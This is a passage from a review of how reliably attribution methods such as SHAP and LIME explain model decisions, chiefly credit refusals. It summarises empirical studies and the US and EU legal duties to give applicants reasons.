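*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested features inside a language model, using 100 pairs of texts that differ by one small edit. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks an affected feature above an unaffected one, so guessing scores 0.5. SHAP and Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something but only 0.51 to 0.52 when it removed something, possibly because attributions divide credit among the things that are present and so easily miss the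 effect of something missing. A refused applicant may need to hear that kind of reason, such as the lack of a guarantor.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

In all these tests the tester knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the case where the tester does not. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children in one age group and trained a network that came to rely on the tag. When they added the tag to other X-rays, this network predicted that age group more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a network trained without the tag. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and with two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

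They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on images with the tag:

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlight the tag, but for the dogs they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't use it. Someone who suspected the tag and checked the map would have concluded that both networks relied on it. Adding the tag to some images and checking whether the predictions change distinguishes the two networks much better, and needs no attribution method.

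Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at ordinary images, which have no tag to highlight. The two networks' maps for these images differed considerably (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39), but a hospital with only one network has no sound copy to compare it with. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the tester knew about the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Some saw attribution maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Among people who had not been warned about false cues, those without explanations gave both the flawed and the sound classifier a median of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed one 3 and the sound one 4. The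 maps apparently made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the flawed classifier. With SmoothGrad, the flawed classifier's median was still 3 among people who had been warned. It fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and a different kind of tool, which tests for a concept that the user names.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. More recent work tries to rely less on what a person notices. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray although people can't see how. Their method ranks image regions by average attribution across a dataset. It then compares the tested model's ranking with those of a model trained to predict sex and a model trained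 on balanced data. The auditor no longer has to see the cue, but still has to suspect that the model uses sex and know each patient's sex.

A lender could plant a cue in its training data, retrain a copy of its model on that data and check whether its explainer finds the cue. Success would show that the explainer can find that kind of cue in the retrained copy, but the deployed model might rely on a different kind.

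### Deleting features and watching the score

Deletion tests, such as the one on scanned documents in the previous section, don't need a planted cue. A ranking passes if removing its top features sharply changes the model's output.

The result of a deletion test depends on what the tester substitutes for the deleted features. In the toy loan model, the applicant has income 1 and savings 3, and her score is the smaller of the two. If the tester replaces deleted features with 0, deleting either one lowers her score to 0, so every ranking passes equally well. If the tester instead uses an average of 2 for each, deleting income raises her score to 2 and deleting savings changes nothing. The test therefore favors whichever explainer used a similar reference. Deletion can also create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with a gray hole in it. The output may then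 change because the input is strange rather than because the deleted features were important.

A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the same features from the training data and trains a new model, so the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. But the new model may rely on a substitute. If a lender's model relies on income, and the debt ratio carries the same information, the retrained model can use the debt ratio and stay just as accurate. Income then looks unimportant, although the deployed model depended on it. ROAR also ranks features for a whole dataset, so it can't check one applicant's explanation.

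In practice, this test may hardly separate the methods. *AGOP-IxG* ran it on two public datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults, deleting up to half the features. On the income data, accuracy averaged between 79% and 80% over the whole range of deletions, compared with 81.5% with none deleted. Integrated Gradients came first on that dataset and LIME on the other, both by tiny margins. The paper concludes that all the methods found comparably important features. However, it didn't include a random ranking for comparison, so the test may be too insensitive to tell good rankings from bad ones.

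### Reading the economy off a model

Some researchers use attributions to learn about the world instead of the model. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, screened more than 700 papers in business research and collected 150 that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42% contained conclusions about the data, for example that a feature with positive SHAP values increases customer satisfaction. Another 15% used ambiguous wording.

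To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications in which a known linear formula decided the outcome, and trained a neural network that was right 86% of the time. The formula favored married applicants, but for one of them, John, SHAP gave marriage a negative value. It also ranked his lack of late payments first, although credit score had the largest true effect. Across 100 applicants, SHAP did no better than random numbers at identifying the direction or order of the effects, while LIME did better, but still not well.

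They then generated 100 more datasets with 3 to 100 independent features and no noise. With more than about 20 features, SHAP generally got the direction right less than half the time, and LIME usually got it right about half the time.

SHAP's poor result follows from its definition. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign to its weight for everyone who is below average on that feature. If half the people are below average, SHAP's signs match the true effects about half the time, even when every value is exact. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6.

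LIME's result needs another explanation, because its coefficients are closer to slopes. Ragodos and colleagues suggest that with more features, more models fit the data equally well, so the trained model may have learned the wrong effects. No explainer can correct that. Even when the network in the loan simulation separated approvals from refusals almost perfectly, neither method recovered all the effects.

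Their remedies include doing this division, giving LIME more samples and a wider kernel, and averaging over several models. On real home-loan data from Boston, these remedies brought the attributions closer to the results of a published regression. The regression may also be wrong, so closer agreement with it doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are more accurate. Ragodos and colleagues advise researchers to use attributions to suggest hypotheses and then test those hypotheses in other ways, which seems right.

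### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the most realistic of these tests with people, in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed an online retailer's transactions. The retailer's model approves or rejects most transactions by itself and sends the uncertain ones to analysts. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then both with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models. Each explanation listed six features.

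Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts. They reused the earlier transactions but gave each analyst only ones that he or she hadn't seen. They also made several changes:

- They used the real fraud rate of 15%, where the earlier experiment had raised it to 50%.
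- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague.
- The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, because missing a fraud costs the retailer more than blocking an honest customer.
- Two further groups of transactions came with fake explanations, which listed either random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

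| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: time | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: time | 2022: sure of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 s | 9.5% | 79 s | 12% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 8.9% | 51 s | 24% |
| … with SHAP | 60% | 46 s | 9.7% | 67 s | 27% |
| … with TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 s | 10.0% | 66 s | 33% |
| … with LIME | 59% | 50 s | 11.6% | 58 s | 36% |
| … with random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56 s | – |
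| … with irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62 s | – |

In the 2021 study, the score made the analysts faster but no more accurate than chance, and explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy. That improvement wasn't statistically significant, even though Jesus and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of a false positive. The 2022 study didn't reproduce it. The score again made analysts faster, but explanations slowed them down without reducing lost revenue, and real explanations were no better than random features. The differences in lost revenue between the score alone and the real explanations, including LIME's higher figure, could all be due to chance.

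The analysts' opinions of the explanations poorly predicted how well they decided with them. In 2022 they were most confident with LIME, and rated the available information as high quality for 68% of those transactions, compared with 54% when they had only the score. But the LIME group had the highest losses. In 2021 the same three people had liked LIME least. They rated the fake explanations much lower than the real ones but decided just as well with them. Some of the ratings may reflect the order of the experiment, since the analysts saw the methods one after another and not in random order.

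An earlier study with doctors had a more encouraging result. Five anesthesiologists were better at anticipating dangerously low blood oxygen when they had a model's prediction with SHAP values than when they had neither. But Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that no group saw the prediction alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction. In the 2022 fraud experiment, people took 12 seconds less per transaction with SHAP than with only the raw data, but 28 seconds less with the score alone. Without the score-only comparison, SHAP would have been credited with the 12-second saving.

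Many other studies ask people to predict a model's output from an explanation, which is easier to arrange. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment in which how well people did on this test didn't predict whether explanations helped with the real task. Technical training may not prevent mistakes, since Carmichael and Scheirer cite studies in which data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much or misunderstood them.

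The fraud results also show that an accurate attribution can be useless. SHAP computed its values from the model's trees without sampling coalitions, yet analysts did as well with random features. They could already see the transaction, so a list of six features may have added little. The experiments used only three analysts, one retailer and transactions with uncertain model scores, so they can't show how explanations would affect a loan officer, or whether people follow a confident model when it is wrong. The analysts were also using explanations to make decisions, whereas the applicant wants to know why the model refused her. An explanation could give her the correct reason even if it would never help an analyst catch a fraud.

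## Evidence from deployed systems and from the law on explaining decisions

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020), based on interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organizations, found that most deployed explanation tools served engineers who were debugging a model, not the people affected by it. The sample was small and is now old. In the United States, however, consumer lenders must give refused applicants their reasons. Applicants see only a few short phrases, which the lender may have derived from feature attributions.

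### From attributions to stated reasons

A lender has to identify which features drove a prediction and translate them into reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "Length of employment". *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that lenders often automate the translation, but that someone still has to decide which features belong under which phrase. US rules discourage giving more than four reasons, so the explanation leaves out a lot of detail when a model has hundreds of features. Some reasons come from outside the model. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, for example, no attribution of the model's score will show that reason.

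A lender can compute an attribution for each feature and then add up those that share a phrase, or it can group the features first and compute one attribution per group. The two orders generally give different SHAP values (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026, *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*). The toy lender's two savings accounts were an example.

Before computing attributions, Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, credit limit and utilization (the share of the limit in use) into one block, which avoids creating applicants whose utilization contradicts their balance and limit. Six blocks give 64 coalitions, so comparing an applicant with 50 other people takes 3,200 model queries. But the lender can't tell from a large attribution to the block whether to write that the balance is too high or the limit too low.

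### Testing explanation tools on lending models

Blattner and colleagues ran their tests with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization. Five companies that sell explanation tools took part in the test of refusal reasons, and the researchers added four open-source tools. All nine tools explained the same models, which the researchers trained on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression with few features to an XGBoost model and a neural network with hundreds. Each tool named four features that drove the prediction for each of 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10%, the cutoff for refusal.

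Nobody knew the correct explanations, so the researchers used indirect tests. In the neighbor test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model also refused that person. If it often approved the neighbors, something other than the four features must have mattered. In the change test, they improved the applicant's values on those features and recorded how far the predicted chance of default fell.

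| Features named by | Complex models: neighbors approved | Complex models: change in predicted default | Logistic regression: neighbors approved | Logistic regression: change in predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by how much they raised the risk (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

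On the complex models, the four SHAP tools did much better than LIME, which barely beat a random choice. In a harder test, the researchers improved the features most closely correlated with the named ones, instead of the named ones themselves. The features named by the SHAP tools always lowered the predicted risk more than the correlated ones, while those named by LIME did so only 56% of the time. LIME did better on the logistic regression, where its features produced the larger drop in risk, probably because a linear surrogate suits a nearly linear model.

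Part of SHAP's lead comes from using the sign of each attribution. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their attributions alone. The published averages imply that the complex models approved about 19% of those tools' neighbors, almost five times the share for the tools that used the sign. Ignoring the sign is a mistake in a refusal notice, because a fact that strongly favored the applicant can be listed as a reason for refusing her. At least two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, but this can't explain the whole gap. The complex models approved 20% of the neighbors from the best LIME tool and 6% of those from the worst of the four SHAP tools that used the sign.

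The tools often selected different features for the same refusal. On the complex models, two of the four SHAP tools typically had 1.8 of the four features in common, and two LIME tools had only 0.3. Some of these differences are harmless, such as when one tool selects mortgage payments 30 days late and another selects payments 60 days late. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 broader types, the overlap rose to 2.3 for SHAP and 1.5 for LIME.

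However, agreement on broad categories is weak evidence of accuracy because it also happens by chance. When the researchers used only four categories, based on the type of loan product, the LIME tools agreed on 3.6 out of four for the logistic regression. The SHAP tools agreed on fewer, although they had done better than LIME on the neighbor test.

Two lenders that use the same credit file and the same tool can also give an applicant different reasons. For the four SHAP tools, the features named for XGBoost and the neural network overlapped by 30%, the highest overlap between any two models. The models may have relied on different features, so both lenders could be telling the truth.

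The study supports using signed SHAP values to find what drives a complex model's refusals. It did not assess how those drivers are translated into reason codes, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature descriptions from the companies, so a lender could pass both tests and still send out misleading phrases.

### Reasons for refusal are not a route to approval

Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies to suggest changes, preferably no more than four per applicant, that would get each applicant approved within a year. Some tools needed far more than four.

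| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% |

The best tool got 98% of applicants past XGBoost's cutoff, but only by changing 235 features per person. Between a quarter and almost half of the proposed changes were bigger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data. Some applicants were also so far above the 10% cutoff that no realistic plan would have helped them.

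For about a third of applicants, none of the four reasons for refusal appeared in the company's plan for getting approved. A refusal notice can therefore be accurate but still be poor advice on how to get approved. This is consistent with the proofs that attributions can't reliably show what would happen if a feature changed.

### The comparison group can change the reason

Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit data to test how much the stated reason for a refusal depends on the comparison group. They trained a tree model, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants and explained 400 refusals in each of five simulated populations. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, either drawn at random or chosen because the model's trees most often sorted them into the same leaves as the applicant.

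Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed it for only about 7%. A lender that improves its model but accepts the software's default comparison group may therefore be overlooking the choice that affects its stated reasons more.

The researchers describe in detail one case, which they chose because the change was unusually large. The attributions are in log-odds, and a positive number counts against the applicant.

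| | Refused applicant | 50 random people who just passed | 50 similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 53% | 53% on average | 27% on average |
| Has an account 30 or more days late | Yes | 54% of them | All of them |
| Attribution to late payments | – | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution to card debt | – | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference in score | – | 1.76 | 1.75 |

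Both explanations are correct for the comparison group they use. The applicant stands out from the random group for late payments but not for card debt. Everyone in the similar group has also paid late, so the main difference from that group is card debt.

The random group also made the length of the applicant's credit history count against them by 0.40, even though their oldest account was over 24 years old. The simulated risk formula deliberately treats short histories as less risky for people who use a lot of their limit, so the attribution describes the model correctly. But an applicant who read "length of credit history" on a refusal notice would probably conclude that theirs was too short.

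US rules don't specify which group to use. Both groups in the simulation consist of people who barely passed, so both seem to fit one of the official suggestions described in the first section. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) dates those suggestions to 1985.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a comparison close to the cutoff, because the notice should show where the application fell short. This seems right. The Wells Fargo method mentioned earlier allows such a comparison, but the worked example in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses a profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. That profile has a predicted default risk of 1.6%, while the imaginary lender accepts applicants with a risk of up to 25%. An applicant compared with that profile can be marked down for a feature on which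 she was already good enough.

Even with the right comparison group, SHAP can hide a useful reason because it divides joint effects among features. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. If the card-use figure was wrong, correcting it would remove all 4, but the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

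Ranking features by what happens when each one changes alone can miss features that contributed to the decision. If a penalty applies whenever either of two facts is bad, and both are, fixing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so the ranking would list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking a notice should use. A lender could reduce the problem by computing both rankings and examining the cases where they disagree.

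### Holding the model and buying a score

A lender that has its own model can choose the comparison group, compute exact SHAP values if the model is tree-based, and check any stated reason by querying the model. If it buys scores from a vendor instead, it may receive only a number and a few reason codes. The vendor usually doesn't know which applicants that lender barely approves, so its reasons probably compare the applicant with some other group.

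The problem gets worse if the lender feeds the purchased score into its own model. SHAP can then show that the score was the main reason for a refusal, but not what lowered the score. Under Regulation B, the main US rule on refusal notices, the lender can't just give as its reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender also can't use past scores to estimate what lowered the score, because such estimates are too inaccurate for individual cases.

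A lender that buys scores from a third party's model must still explain its decisions, according to a JD Supra legal commentary on the 2022 federal guidance. The lender's contract therefore has to provide either reasons computed by comparison with its own approved applicants or enough queries to the model for the lender to compute those reasons itself.

### Monitoring many cases at once

Attributions can also be used to monitor a model, which depends much less on each one being accurate. A loan can take months or years to go bad, so a lender can't immediately measure its model's accuracy on new applicants. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes comparing the distribution of attributions for new applicants with the distribution for the training data. If the two differ, the model is responding to something new.

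Suppose a lender's score is income plus savings. Over a year, applicants' average income rises by 1 and their average savings fall by 1. The average score stays the same, so a lender that monitors only scores may miss the change. The average attribution rises by 1 for income and falls by 1 for savings. Monitoring the features would also reveal the change, but it would equally flag changes in features that the model ignores. Mougan Navarro reports that attributions gave a more sensitive signal of changed model behavior than methods that compare the data directly.

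Individual attributions don't need to be very accurate here, because random errors average out. With 100 queries per explanation, the typical error in the earlier example was 4.5 points. If the errors are independent, the average over 10,000 applicants is off by only about 0.05 points. A poor choice of background rows also does less harm if the lender uses the same rows for both periods. A single applicant doesn't benefit from either effect, because they get one explanation with its full error.

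Monitoring attributions can miss a decline in a model's accuracy, because attributions depend only on the model and the applicants. In a recession, the same kinds of people may default more often. The model would score them as before and their attributions wouldn't change, although the predictions had become too optimistic. The lender still has to compare predictions with repayments once these are known.

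The choice of tool also matters for monitoring. In Blattner and colleagues' tests on data from a different period, some tools identified features that accounted for much of the change in the model's predictions, while others did no better than picking features at random.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) use the same idea to compare social groups in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. They train a second model to predict a person's group from the attributions alone. If it can't beat chance, they say that the original model treats the groups equally. They prove that when the attributions follow the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too. The reverse isn't true, because differences in two features' attributions can cancel out in the total.

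The second model can beat chance even when the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the lender adds each applicant's income and savings, but men tend to have more income and women more savings. The second model could then guess a person's sex from the attributions. Mougan and colleagues' own example of unequal treatment has this form. Ferrara (2026) therefore goes too far in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* by writing that beating chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". A positive result is a good reason to investigate, and the lender can then query the model about applicants who are identical except for sex.

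### United States: a duty without a method

The main American and European laws on explaining automated decisions don't name SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method, and they set no standard for how stable an explanation must be.

In the United States, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. The reasons must therefore be faithful to the model, but the lender decides how to test that.

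The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once gave more specific guidance. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to refusals based on complex algorithms. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when the listed reasons didn't accurately describe the decision.

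The bureau has since withdrawn both. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. According to the notice, as quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

Shanklin and colleagues report that the statute and the official interpretation still stand after the withdrawal. A final rule from April 2026 removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, but kept the duty to give reasons.

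Lenders also lost little technical guidance, because the 2022 circular told them to "validate the accuracy" of their explanation methods without saying how, as Blattner and colleagues note. It didn't explain what a lender should do if its leading reason changes when it retrains the model, which Caraker and colleagues found can happen with correlated features.

### Europe: explanation against trade secrecy

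The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a vendor's credit score in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know what this right covered.

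The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A list of attributions doesn't provide that information, which comes from querying the model directly with changed data.

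Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. National law can't require that trade secrets always come first.

Someone who knows an applicant's data and the reference values can work out a linear model's weights from numerical attributions. Reason codes reveal much less. Blattner and colleagues mention that broad codes help American lenders protect sensitive details of how they assess applicants. However, vague codes make it harder for an applicant to notice an error.

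An authority that reviews a secret model should ask for query access as well as the company's explanations, because a model's owner can make perturbation-based explanations misleading. Sarpong and Commey give a similar warning in their survey, but in general terms about attributions.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 covers what the company that builds a system must tell the organization that uses it. That organization must be able to interpret the system's output, and the instructions must describe any features that help explain it. A lender that buys scores could use this article to demand more information from its vendor.

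Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organization that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so its overlap with the Court of Justice's ruling will matter in credit cases.

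Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable feature rankings are among the "known and foreseeable" circumstances that Article 13 requires builders to disclose. This reading is not official. It is plausible where the ranking is part of what the builder supplies, but Article 13 doesn't specify how much instability would count.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders and vendors should therefore check the current consolidated text for their deadlines.

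### What banking supervisors make of SHAP and LIME

Banking supervisors treat explanations mainly as a way to control the risks of using a model. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss this in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors. They warn that techniques such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. They also suggest that supervisors could accept models that are harder to explain if the models perform better and the bank has adequate safeguards.

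That trade-off makes sense for a model that estimates how much capital a bank needs, where other controls can catch an error. It is harder to justify for loan refusals. Better predictions may benefit the bank and its customers on average, but a refused applicant is still owed accurate reasons for her own case.

According to a law firm's commentary on LexBlog, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) devoted part of a special edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* to how lenders derive reasons for refusing credit from machine-learning models.
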